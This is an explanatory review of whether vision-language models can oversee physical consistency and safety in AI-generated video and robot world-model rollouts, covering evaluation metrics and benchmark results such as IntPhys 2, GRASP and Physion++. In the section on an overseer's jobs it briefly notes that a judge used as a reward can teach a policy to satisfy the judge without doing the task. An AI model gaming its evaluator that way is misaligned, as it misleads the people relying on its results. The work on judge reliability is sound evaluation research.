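# Can Vision-Language Models Serve as Overseers of Physical Consistency?

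## What an overseer of physical consistency has to do

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's recent GPT models and Alibaba's downloadable Qwen-VL family are examples. Asked about a clip, a VLM can describe the scene, count the objects in it, or assess whether the events in it are physically possible. Researchers increasingly use VLMs to check whether AI-generated video obeys the laws of physics, whether a robot did its task, and whether anything unsafe happened during the task.

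A VLM that assesses a video acts as a judge. It acts as an overseer when people or systems act on its verdict, for example by adding a clip to a training set, carrying out a robot's plan, or choosing one video model over another. An overseer may have to catch physical violations, which are events in a video that could not happen in the real world, such as an object vanishing or passing through another. It may also have to catch unsafe interactions, which are physically possible events that harm, or are likely to harm, people, objects or the robot. Whether today's VLMs are fit for the role depends on which of these they must catch and how people use the verdict.

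### How a vision-language model reads video

A VLM receives a video as a set of still frames. Software samples only some of the frames because processing all of them takes too much computation. A vision encoder, a neural network usually trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, turns each sampled frame into a grid of numerical vectors, roughly one per patch of the image. A connector (often called a projector) converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors, or visual tokens, together with the written question and produces a text answer. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the visual part of this chain as z = P(E(x)), where x is the frames, E the encoder, P the connector and z the sequence of visual tokens.

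Each step can lose information. Under the settings in *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how well VLMs locate events in time, Qwen2.5-VL receives two frames per second, and its encoder merges every two consecutive frames. Other models take a fixed number of frames however long the video is. The gap between neighbouring frames then grows with the length of the clip (*Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, 2026). Sixteen frames are about half a second apart in an eight-second clip and about five seconds apart in an eighty-second one. The language model can also take only a limited number of visual tokens, and Wu and colleagues warn that strong compression can remove brief events and small objects.

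The encoder often does little to connect one moment with another. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) notes that the encoders in three open models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and PLM, process one frame or one pair of frames at a time and do not compare frames across longer stretches. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that treats every sampled frame as a separate picture and puts a written timestamp before its visual tokens. In designs like these, the language model has to work out motion by comparing tokens from different moments. Many physical violations are visible only through that comparison. For example, a cup can plausibly sit on either side of a table, but it cannot get from one side to the other without crossing the space between.

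### What video generators and robot world models are for

Video generators produce video from text, an image or earlier frames. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists filmmaking, advertising, interactive simulation and AI for physical agents among their applications. A physical error is embarrassing in an advertisement, but more serious when the video is used in place of the real world.

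A robot world model is a video generator that predicts what a robot's camera would show if the robot took given actions. Each predicted video is called a rollout. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists five uses for these models: producing synthetic experience for training, filtering candidate actions, supporting a search over plans, serving as a practice environment, and scoring outcomes. A policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Another survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), describes how developers use rollouts to estimate how well a policy will perform before they put it on a physical robot. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses rollouts for planning. A policy proposes several action sequences, the world model renders a video of each, a VLM picks the best video, and the robot executes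 the corresponding actions.

An impossible event in a rollout can spoil any of these uses. If a gripper closes on empty air and the cup rises anyway, a failed grasp looks like a success. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that in contact-heavy tasks, small errors in the world model quickly grow into hallucinated events and then inconsistent policy rankings. *Data Pyramid* adds that a generated video may not contain actions a robot could execute, and calls for filtering, and for calibration against real robots or physics-based data. A VLM judge is one possible filter.

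### Four questions about one clip

An overseer may face four different questions about the same clip:

- Does it look real?
- Is it physically possible?
- Did the robot do the task?
- Was it safe?

It is easy to fold them into one score, and any two of the answers can come apart.

A video can look real without being physically possible. Wu and colleagues call a video temporally coherent when some measure of the difference between each frame and the next stays within a set tolerance. They call it world-consistent when at least one admissible history of the world, filmed by a camera, could have produced every frame. If an object changes identity while out of shot, the video can still be temporally coherent, but it is not world-consistent. A hard cut breaks temporal coherence without affecting world consistency. *RoboGaze* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing generated robot video,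 describes a clean-looking clip in which a hand passes through a cup between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. VideoScore2, a model trained to score generated video, rated the clip 4 out of 5 on each of visual quality, match with the prompt and physical consistency.

A recording of real events is world-consistent because the world produced it. When the video is unedited footage of a real robot, an overseer therefore only has to judge whether the robot did its task and acted safely.

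Smooth, natural motion is also weak evidence that a robot completed its task. In *MiraBench* (2026), raters judged the quality of motion excellent or good in 60.4% of 210 clips from the robot world model DreamDojo-14B. Yet the robot failed its task in 146 of the clips. The most common cause, found in 66.4% of these failures, was that the robot jittered in place and did nothing effective. Some arms wiggled smoothly without approaching the target.

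A generated clip can follow physics without completing its task, or complete the task while violating physics. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people rate clips from 1 to 5 on physical adherence and, separately, on how well they carried out their instructions. One clip of a robot gripper preserved most of the physics but never finished packing the object, and it scored 4 for physics and 2 for the instruction. Another, in which a human hand completed an insertion while the objects behaved inconsistently, scored 3 for physics and 5 for the instruction. *Masked Visual Actions* guards against clips like the second by counting progress without contact as failure.

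In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted robot movements from generated videos and ran them in a physics simulator, over 101 tasks. Two VLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus, had scored the same videos for physical plausibility, and their scores had essentially no correlation with success in the simulator (r = −0.03). The video generator LTX 2.3 ranked first on the judges' plausibility scores but last on success. Human raters also put LTX 2.3 last on plausibility, so part of the mismatch looks like error by the judges rather than a gap between plausible and workable motion. The extraction step also loses information, since reference recordings from the simulator succeeded only 60.4% of the time when put through the same procedure.

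An overseer also has to check for safety violations, which can occur even when the robot completes the task. In *SafeStage* (2026), the robot completed the task but violated the safety requirement in 23.90% of all test runs. In *SafeManip* (2026), between 29% and 42% of runs on a set of simulated kitchen tasks broke at least one safety rule, depending on the policy, and some of those runs counted as successes. *MANIGUARD* (2026) separately counts robots that never engage with the task, because they break no rules and would otherwise inflate the safety figures.

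Safety is also independent of physical consistency and visual realism. An arm that sweeps a full glass off a counter is unsafe but breaks no law of physics, and a generated cup can vanish without hurting anyone. Realistic footage can show a forklift reversing towards a worker, and a flickering clip that looks fake can show a robot safely folding a towel.

Some evaluation methods judge physical realism separately from other qualities. The prompt in *ReWorld* (2026) specifies separate scores for physical realism, task completion, the plausibility of the robot's own body and movement, and visual quality. Under physical realism, it lists vanishing objects, objects that pass through one another, and unnatural floating or sliding. None of the four scores covers safety. *RoboGaze* explicitly excludes safety and warns that an empty failure report does not show that a robot could execute the behaviour.

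### The jobs of an overseer

The verdicts also have different uses. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, distinguishes four: selecting training data, ranking policies or actions, supplying the reward during training, and deciding at run time whether a robot may act. Depending on the use, a mistake can put failures into the training data, promote the wrong version of a policy, teach a policy to satisfy the judge without doing the task, or damage hardware. Judging video divides into five jobs: ranking generators on average, choosing the better of two clips, flagging a single clip, locating and explaining a failure, and warning before harm.

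Ranking generators is the task that tolerates the most judge error, because errors on single clips average out. Ma and colleagues used their own judge, RoboJudge-9B, to rank 17 generators on 50 shared prompts. A judge that flags 30% of flawed clips and 20% of sound ones is too unreliable to use on individual clips, but it can still rank generators correctly. If 80% of generator A's clips are flawed and 40% of generator B's are, the judge will flag about 28% of A's clips and 24% of B's, so with several thousand clips from each, it will reliably rank B higher. This works only while the judge's error rates are similar for both generators. If A's flaws are subtler and the judge catches only 20% of them, it will flag 20% of A's clips and rank A above B, even though A is worse. Error rates do vary with the kind of video. Wan and colleagues cite one judge whose accuracy differed by eight points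 between generated rollouts and recordings of the same tasks.

A judge can pick the better of two clips without scoring either one correctly, as long as it ranks them in the right order. If it gives every clip two points too many, it still picks the right one. In tests by Ma and colleagues in October 2026, scores from Gemini 3.7 Flash had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with human ratings of physical adherence (1 means perfect linear agreement, 0 none), the highest of the 29 existing judges. Yet its exact-match accuracy, the share of clips on which it gave the same score as the human reference, was 24.5%, when guessing on a five-point scale gives 20%. GPT-5.2 had a lower correlation, 0.50, but matched the human score on 36.6% of clips. Gemini's result is therefore more promising for choosing between candidates, while GPT-5.2's is more promising for uses that take a score at face value.

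A judge that flags a single clip has no other clip to compare it with, so it needs a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable that holds across kitchens, camera angles, robots and generators. A shift in its scores that would be harmless in a ranking will then cause many misses or false alarms.

An overseer can correctly flag a video as physically inconsistent but give the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues describe a generated clip in which a piece of ice sprays water without a cause and then grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a failure, but it gave the wrong time and attributed the failure to a shadow artifact that was not there. A yes-or-no test would count that answer as correct, but an engineer using it to repair the generator would look for the wrong problem. This is why Zhang and colleagues had experts record the time, category and explanation of each failure, as well as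 whether one occurred.

To warn of harm before it happens, the judge must also predict the event from the frames it has so far, early enough for a person or a controller to react. Wan and colleagues say the time available for such run-time decisions is a matter of milliseconds. A model that correctly identifies a spill only after the cup has landed would do well on a test with recorded clips, but it would be too late to prevent the spill.

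### Measuring a judge

Because the jobs differ, researchers use several measures, and a judge can look good on one and bad on another.

- A miss is a violation that the judge passes; a false alarm is a sound clip that it flags. The miss rate is a share of the flawed clips only, and the false-alarm rate is a share of the sound clips only.
- Clean accuracy is the share of clips without failures for which the judge reports none. It equals one minus the false-alarm rate.
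- Youden's J, as Zhang and colleagues use it, is the share of real clips that the judge accepts as realistic minus the share of flawed generated clips that it accepts. If it accepts 95% of the real clips and 85% of the flawed ones, J is 0.10. A value of 0 means no discrimination.
- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad clip gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing. It ignores where the line between pass and fail lies. A judge that gives every sound clip 4.8 and every flawed clip 4.6 has a perfect AUC of 1, yet with the line at 3 it misses every violation.
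- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the right clip, and again 0.5 is guessing. Researchers often use matched pairs, two videos alike except for the one feature under test, so that lighting or picture quality cannot decide the answer.
- Description F1 scores a written list of failures. *RoboGaze* matches each reported failure with a human-annotated one and gives partial credit for similar descriptions. Precision is the credit divided by the number of failures reported, recall is the credit divided by the number that exist, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If a clip has two failures and the judge lists four, one of them correctly, precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 1/3.

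Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge misses violations or wrongly flags sound clips. On a balanced test, where half the clips are sound and half contain a violation, a judge that always answers "plausible" scores 50% without examining any of them. Its clean accuracy and miss rate are both 100%, its J is 0 and its AUC is 0.5. A judge that flags every clip also scores 50%, with no misses and a clean accuracy of zero. In general, accuracy on a balanced test equals (1 + J)/2, so the J of 0.10 above corresponds to 55%. VLMs can make a similar error to the judge that always answers "plausible". Zhang and colleagues tested ten VLMs in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and found that they frequently accepted generated clips with clear violations as realistic.

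Outside a balanced test, the result also depends on the base rate, the share of clips that contain a violation. Suppose an overseer screens 10,000 clips, 1% of which contain a violation, and catches 90% of the clips with violations. The table compares two false-alarm rates, the averages that *RoboGaze* reports for its own multi-stage checking (15%) and for plain step-by-step prompting (83%).

| | 15% false alarms | 83% false alarms |
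|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Sound clips flagged, out of 9,900 | 1,485 | 8,217 |
| Total flags | 1,575 | 8,307 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 6% | about 1% |

Even the better judge is wrong in about 94 of every 100 flags, because physically consistent clips outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1. Flags are much more reliable when flawed clips are common. Zhang and colleagues found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of generated clips with an outside viewpoint. At that rate, the judge with a 15% false-alarm rate would be right in about 97% of its flags.

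Wan and colleagues ask researchers to report misses and false alarms separately, since a miss puts a failure into the training data while a false alarm throws usable data away. In the example with a 1% base rate, someone cleaning a training set might be content with the better judge, because discarding every flagged clip leaves 8,425, of which only 10 contain a violation. If each flag stopped a working robot, the same judge would prevent 90 accidents and miss 10, but it would also stop the robot 1,485 times unnecessarily.

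## Object permanence, continuity and solidity

Many of the violations an overseer must catch break simple rules about objects. A cup that vanishes behind a robot's arm, or a gripper that sinks into a table, looks wrong even to people who have never studied physics. Psychologists call this everyday understanding of how objects behave "intuitive physics". Researchers test AI models for it with short simulated clips in which an object either obeys or breaks one rule. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests four rules: object permanence, immutability, spatio-temporal continuity and solidity.

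### The four principles

| Principle | Rule | Possible event | Impossible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | An object goes on existing when it is out of sight. | A ball rolls behind a screen. The screen lifts and the ball is there. | The screen lifts and the ball is gone, though nothing removed it. |
| Immutability | An object keeps its shape, size and colour unless something changes them. | A red cube slides behind a wall and comes out as a red cube. | The red cube comes out as a blue one. |
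| Spatio-temporal continuity | An object moves along an unbroken path. | A ball passes behind one screen, crosses the gap in full view, and passes behind a second screen. | The ball goes behind the first screen and comes out from the second without crossing the gap. |
| Solidity | Two solid objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time. | A ball hits a brick and bounces off. | The ball rolls through the brick. |

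The rules apply to ordinary solid objects, and immutability forbids only spontaneous change. A balloon may burst and a painter may turn a red cube blue. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test, calls the same principle unchangeableness.

A single clip can count as a violation of more than one principle. Jassim and colleagues describe a ball that rolls behind a screen and comes out on the far side of a barrier. The viewer cannot tell whether it jumped over the space in between, which violates continuity, or passed through the barrier, which violates solidity. Researchers also classify violations differently. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) illustrates broken permanence with an object that disappears behind a screen and reappears somewhere else, which fits the definition of a continuity violation just as well. Scores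 for separate principles are therefore less comparable between tests than their names suggest.

### Violation of expectation

The method behind these tests comes from research on infants. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1954 that children develop object permanence gradually, by acting on things, and treated it as the defining achievement of the sensorimotor stage, the first in his account of development (*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) summarises the view). But young babies are poor at reaching and searching, and might know more than their actions show, so later psychologists measured where babies look instead.

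In a violation-of-expectation test, a researcher shows an infant closely matched possible and impossible events and times how long the infant looks at each. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that the infant expected something else. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a box standing behind a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge, hiding the box on the way. In the possible event, the screen stopped where the box would block it. In the impossible event, it swung all the way down through the space the box should have filled. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. They had already watched the screen make the full swing repeatedly with no box behind it, so they were not simply reacting to an unfamiliar movement.

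Researchers have applied the method to AI in two ways. For models that predict how a video will continue, they measure surprise by the size of the prediction error. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, caution that the error over a whole clip may not come from the place and moment of the violation. VLMs can answer questions, so Jassim and colleagues ask them whether the events are plausible.

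Asking a VLM to judge a clip is a harder test than measuring how long infants look at an event. The infants only had to respond differently, on average, to two kinds of event, while the VLM has to give a verdict on a single clip without seeing the other clip in the pair. An overseer that flags individual clips has a similar task.

### How IntPhys 2 works

IntPhys 2 consists of 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, which researchers at Meta made with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. The main set has 1,012 videos from 253 scenes, graded as easy, medium or hard. Easy scenes show brightly coloured spheres and cubes on a tiled floor, while hard ones show realistic objects, such as suitcases and air-conditioning units, against busy backgrounds. A held-out set has another 344 videos from 86 scenes, which Meta publishes without the answers so that developers cannot train on them.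 The remaining 60 videos, from five very simple scenes, are for adjusting a model before the test.

Every scene includes an occlusion, in which something goes out of view for a time. In some scenes, a sheet of fabric rises in front of the object or a hot-air balloon drifts past it. In others, the camera moves behind a wall and comes back. Objects tend to stay hidden longer than in earlier tests. To judge the clip, a model has to remember what was there before the occlusion and compare it with what is there afterwards.

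The scenes come in sets of four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, and in two of the videos a brick stands in the way. Both with and without the brick, the ball changes course in one video and carries straight on in the other.

| | Ball changes course | Ball carries straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

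A clip is possible if there is a brick and the ball changes course, or if there is no brick and the ball keeps its course. The other two combinations are impossible, so a judge needs both facts. A judge that relies only on whether there is a brick must give the same answer to both videos in a row of the table, and will be right about one of them. The same is true of the columns for a judge that relies only on the ball's movement. Both judges score 50%, as does one that calls every clip plausible. Lighting, picture quality and choice of objects do not help, because they are the same across the set.

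The same layout works for permanence. An object is present or absent before a sheet rises, and present or absent after it drops. Seeing a ball at the end is then not enough to tell whether the video is physically possible, because the ball was there from the start in one video and appeared from nowhere in another.

Partial understanding should still raise the score. Suppose a judge marks a video as impossible when a ball passes through a brick, but not when a ball swerves on an empty path. It would classify three of the four brick videos correctly, or 75%. No model that Bordes and colleagues tested came near that figure across the main set.

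### The 2025 results

Bordes and colleagues told the models that the videos came from a simulator and asked whether the objects behaved plausibly by Earth's standards. They told the models to ignore the quality of the simulation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Easy scenes | Whole main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.2 | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
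| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.0 | 52.3 | 49.1 |

Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts video and does not answer in text, so Bordes and colleagues scored it by its prediction error ("surprise"). The other four models are VLMs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.6% corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.11, compared with 0.93 for the human score.

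The main-set scores overstate the models' performance. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times, with different prompts and numbers of frames, and reported the best run in each column. A program that guessed at random on 1,012 clips would score about 52.6% on the best of twelve independent runs. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than that, and GPT-4o did only slightly better. The held-out scores avoid this bias because each comes from a single run. Random guessing on the 344 held-out clips would score between about 45% and 55% in 95% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just outside that range, and GPT-4o scored within it.

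The test procedure also favored the human score. Three people rated each video for plausibility from 1 to 4, and the score of 96.4% counts the majority judgment. If the raters made mistakes independently, a single rater would have been right about 89% of the time. Raters also saw all four videos of a scene, mixed in random order with other videos, while the models judged each video alone. These differences may explain part of the gap between humans and models, but they are unlikely to explain 40 percentage points.

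People found permanence the easiest principle and judged every fixed-camera permanence video correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64% on the same videos and between 55% and 56% on continuity and solidity. It also scored 64% on immutability with a moving camera, about the same as its best permanence result. These scores are again from the best runs on small groups of clips, and Bordes and colleagues warn that such scores are volatile.

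A VLM sees only a sample of a video's frames. Bordes and colleagues varied the sample from 10 to 120 frames per clip and found that most models got worse as the number grew. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked for "yes" or "no" than for 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL could not follow the instruction to answer with a digit. Anyone using a VLM as a judge would therefore have to test the model with the exact prompt and number of frames they plan to use.

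### From GRASP to newer models

When Jassim and colleagues published GRASP, video VLMs were too weak for their failures to reveal much about their understanding of physics. GRASP has two levels, both made with the Unity game engine. Level 1 tests whether a model can recognise simple visual facts, such as a ball's colour or the direction it is rolling. Level 2 has 16 tests of intuitive physics, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos, for 4,096 in all. These tests cover permanence, continuity, solidity, unchangeableness, gravity, support, collision and inertia.

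Jassim and colleagues tested seven versions of four models: Video-LLaMA, PandaGPT, VTimeLLM and Video-ChatGPT. All scored at or below 50% on Level 2, while people scored about 80%. Some models fell below 50% because they gave answers other than "yes" or "no". But the models had already failed much of Level 1. The best model identified which of four directions a ball was rolling in only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so these models could not be relied on to notice a ball bouncing the wrong way.

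By the following year, models did much better on the visual part. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested three families of open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, each in three sizes, on both GRASP and IntPhys 2. It used four of the Level 1 tests, which covered colour, shape, movement and direction. The largest Qwen2.5-VL averaged 99.7% on these when the researchers read its answer from the probabilities it gave to each option, but 83.7% when it wrote its answer freely.

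Scores on the physics tests had hardly changed. No model exceeded 54% on Level 2 of GRASP, including the proprietary Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 53.7%. On IntPhys 2, the largest open models reached at most 52%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, though Jassim and colleagues had suggested that size might help. On IntPhys 2, the InternVL2.5 model with 78 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored a little below the one with 8 billion.

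A few scores were well above the averages. The 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 scored 97.7% on one GRASP test about gravity and support after describing the video. But the descriptions could also be badly wrong. For a simple clip of an orange ball rolling up a ramp without slowing down, the largest models of all three families either invented details or left out important ones. The vision encoder's output does contain some of the relevant information. Ballout and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on it could separate GRASP's plausible and implausible clips well above chance, although the models' own answers did not do so.

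Ballout and colleagues gave the models ten frames per clip, sampled at one frame per second. That is probably enough to see that a ball is missing after a screen lifts, but it leaves out most of the ball's path. The low scores therefore apply to VLMs given sparsely sampled video, which is a common setup. *IntPhys 2* reports that extra frames rarely helped, which suggests that sparse sampling was not the main obstacle for models of that generation.

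### What newer tests add

The most recent IntPhys 2 scores are for open models. In July 2026, *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 on the main set. With a direct question, the four models scored between 48.0% and 50.1%. They scored between 48.4% and 50.0% on Level 2 of GRASP. In May 2026, *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, InternVL2.5 and VideoLLaMA3, on IntPhys 2 and found the same overall result.

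Both teams also split the scores by type of clip, which shows how the models arrive at 50%.

| Model, on IntPhys 2 | Possible clips judged correctly | Impossible clips judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.5% | 6.9% | 50.2% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 80.2% | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 1.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.9% | 23.9% | 49.9% |

InternVL3.5 passed nearly every clip, so its clean accuracy was 98.6%, but it missed almost 99% of the violations. Qwen3-VL flagged 23.9% of the impossible clips and 24.1% of the possible ones, so its flags carried no information about which clips were impossible. Lowering the threshold for a flag would not make either model a useful judge on this test unless the model also became better at telling possible clips from impossible ones.

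The published scores for the leading proprietary models are several generations old. IntPhys 2 results in the research literature stop at Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and none seem to have appeared for Gemini 3 or 4, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6, or recent Claude models. Meta's *Leaderboard* accepts public submissions, so newer results may appear there first. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested are more recent, but at least one of them is small, at 8 billion parameters, and their failure is weak evidence of what a much larger system can do. It is an open question whether the best VLMs of late 2026 still fail at permanence and solidity in controlled scenes.

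In *WorldBench* (2026), all five VLMs tested, from the Gemini and Qwen families, had the most trouble with object permanence and did best on scenes about motion. *WorldBench* suggests that training data probably contains more examples of motion than of permanence. Permanence was among the easier principles in IntPhys 2, but the results do not conflict because the two tests compare permanence with different kinds of scenes. IntPhys 2 hides objects in all its scenes, so even its continuity and solidity clips depend on memory.

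### Are simulated scenes a fair test?

VLMs learn mostly from footage of the real world, so a silver ball on a computer-generated path may look strange to them. Jassim and colleagues raised this possibility. Odd events also happen in simulated worlds, where objects in video games do vanish and pass through walls. If unfamiliarity explains the low scores, a model could fail IntPhys 2 and still competently judge footage of a real kitchen.

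People scored 96.4% on the same IntPhys 2 clips after watching only ten examples, all of them plausible, and without being told what kinds of violation to expect. The clips therefore contain enough visible evidence for a correct verdict. The human score does not prove that the test is equally fair to a VLM, though, because most adults have seen animation and video games and have handled objects all their lives. People scored only about 80% on GRASP's plainer videos, partly because they could not see the wrong angle of a bounce in one of the inertia tests.

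The models' results are better evidence against the objection. Qwen2.5-VL identified shapes, colours and movement in GRASP's simulated scenes almost perfectly, so the artificial look did not stop it from recognising what was there. In IntPhys 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64.4% on the easy scenes, which show plain coloured shapes, and 54.5% on the hard scenes, which are the most realistic. If unfamiliar graphics were the main problem, it should have done better on the hard scenes. Those scenes are also more cluttered, so realism is not the only difference, but the result does not support the objection.

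Tests based on real footage address the question more directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues built PriorPair by taking clips, mostly from collections of real video, and pairing each with an altered version. Experts removed or rearranged parts of the footage, or used a video generator to change it. Some pairs test permanence (e.g. a ball vanishes after going behind something), and others test immutability (e.g. a dog turns into a sheep). A model gets credit only if it judges both clips in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

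GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL all scored 0% on the pairs in which something appeared or disappeared. They scored 80%, 60% and 70%, respectively, on the pairs in which something changed its identity or properties. There are only about ten test pairs of each kind, so the exact figures mean little. Still, all three models failed on vanishing objects even in familiar scenes, and did far better when the object stayed in view but visibly changed. An overseer may therefore find a missing object harder to catch than one that has turned into something else.

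## Support, contact and causality

Objects also act on one another. A table holds up a cup, a hand pushes the cup, and the push sends it over the edge. An overseer has to recognise these relations to detect errors such as a cup hovering in mid-air or a block moving before the gripper reaches it.

### Telling a relation from a coincidence

Support is what holds an object up. A curtain may touch both its rail and a lamp, but only the rail supports it, because the curtain would fall without the rail but stay in place without the lamp. Support also depends on position, since a block resting on another stays up only while its centre of mass is above the block beneath. A uniform cube can therefore overhang by up to half its width.

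Contact is touch that transmits force. Two objects can overlap in an image without touching, as when a gripper passes 10 cm in front of a cup. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rebuilds a video as a simulation, and they do not accept closeness alone as proof of contact. An effect of the force, such as a dent or a sudden change of direction, is better evidence. But contact can also have no visible effect, as when a hand presses on a heavy crate without moving it.

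In physical causality, an outcome depends on an earlier interaction. If a ball knocks over a bottle, the bottle would have stayed upright without the collision. This "what if" check fails if a second ball was about to hit the bottle, because the bottle would have fallen anyway. The viewer then has to trace which ball toppled it.

A cause must come before its effect, but not every earlier event is a cause. If a red ball hits a green one, and then a blue ball that was already rolling leaves the table, the collision did not cause the blue ball to leave. *PhysMind* instructs its VLM to rule out any collision that does not precede the outcome, and then to look for a chain of contacts linking the remaining collisions to the outcome.

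An object that moves just before something touches it is a harder case. Suppose a cup starts to slide a tenth of a second before a gripper reaches it, and the two then move together. The gripper's push cannot have started the motion, even though the clip looks like a push. The clip therefore contains a physical violation, unless something else moved the cup, such as a jolt to the table. A VLM that receives two frames per second may get one frame of the cup at rest with the gripper some way off and another of the gripper touching the cup after it has moved, and an ordinary push can produce the same two frames.

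### Support: learning from block towers

Young children learn about support partly by stacking things and watching them fall. In February 2026, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested whether a VLM also learns more from trying than from seeing correct answers. They used simulated pictures of two to four coloured cubes, with one cube out of place, and set four tasks:

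- Say whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable.
- Give the sideways distance that would centre the displaced top block.
- Give the sideways distance that would centre a block lying on the floor beside the tower.
- Give the sideways and upward distances that would put the floor block on top of the tower.

The researchers trained separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 10,000 pictures for each task. Some copies learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), giving 16 answers per picture and receiving a reward for each. On the moving tasks, the reward reached 20 for a perfectly placed block and was negative for a move that left the tower unstable. Other copies learned to reproduce correct answers (supervised fine-tuning).

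Both methods worked well on the task each copy was trained on. On new pictures, the copy trained by trial and error scored 0.94 out of 1 for judging stability, and the copy trained on examples scored 0.97. On the two tasks with a single distance, both kinds of copy scored almost exactly 20.

Little of this carried over to related tasks. The copies that had learned to centre the top block scored slightly below zero when the block was on the floor, even though the answer was still a sideways distance to the centre. Learning carried over somewhat better between tasks that used the same pictures. Copies that had learned to judge stability scored 10.6 and 12.2 out of 20 at centring the top block. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the same copies judged stability correctly about 60% of the time, below the human average.

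Trial and error had no clear advantage over examples, but the interaction was limited to one move and one reward. In an extra experiment, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own. It learned that task too, but could not then do the single-picture version.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could predict a tower's stability from the model's internal activity much more accurately than the model itself could, even before the extra training. Ballout and colleagues had found a similar gap on GRASP. The classifiers' success on the towers does not prove that the model represents support, because a few pixels along the centre line of each picture are enough to determine whether the tower is stable.

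The study used still images and mostly small models, and it trained only a small set of added parameters, so fuller training might generalize better. For now, a developer who trains a judge on one kind of support failure should test it separately on others.

### Contact and hidden properties

Whether two objects will touch can depend on properties that a still image does not reveal, such as weight, friction or bounciness. Physion++ (Tung et al., 2023) tests whether a model can infer such a property from how an object moves and use it to predict whether two objects will touch.

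In one type of scene, a ball rolls into an object, and how the object moves gives evidence of its mass. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects change places. When the curtain lifts, a second collision may knock a red object out of the path of a falling yellow one. The clip stops before the outcome, and the question is whether the two will touch.

The clips come in matched pairs that start from the same arrangement after the curtain but differ in the hidden property and in the outcome. In the example, the red object is heavier in one clip than in the other, and only the earlier collision shows which clip has the heavier one. A model that ignores the hidden property and gives both clips the same answer scores 50% on single clips but never gets both clips in a pair right, while random guessing gets both right in about 25% of pairs.

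Yang and colleagues tested several models on 384 clips, or 192 pairs.

| | Single clips correct | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| PhysMind | 59.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| Random guessing, one run | 49.0% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.5 got both clips right in 43 pairs, one fewer than the random run, but it was not answering at random. The two outcomes in a pair always differ, so a model that gets exactly one clip right must have given the same answer twice. The two percentages therefore imply that GPT-5.5 gave the same answer to both clips in 137 pairs and different answers in 55. Of those 55 pairs, it got both clips right in 43 (78%) and both wrong in 12. Its main weakness was that it seldom changed its answer when the hidden property changed.

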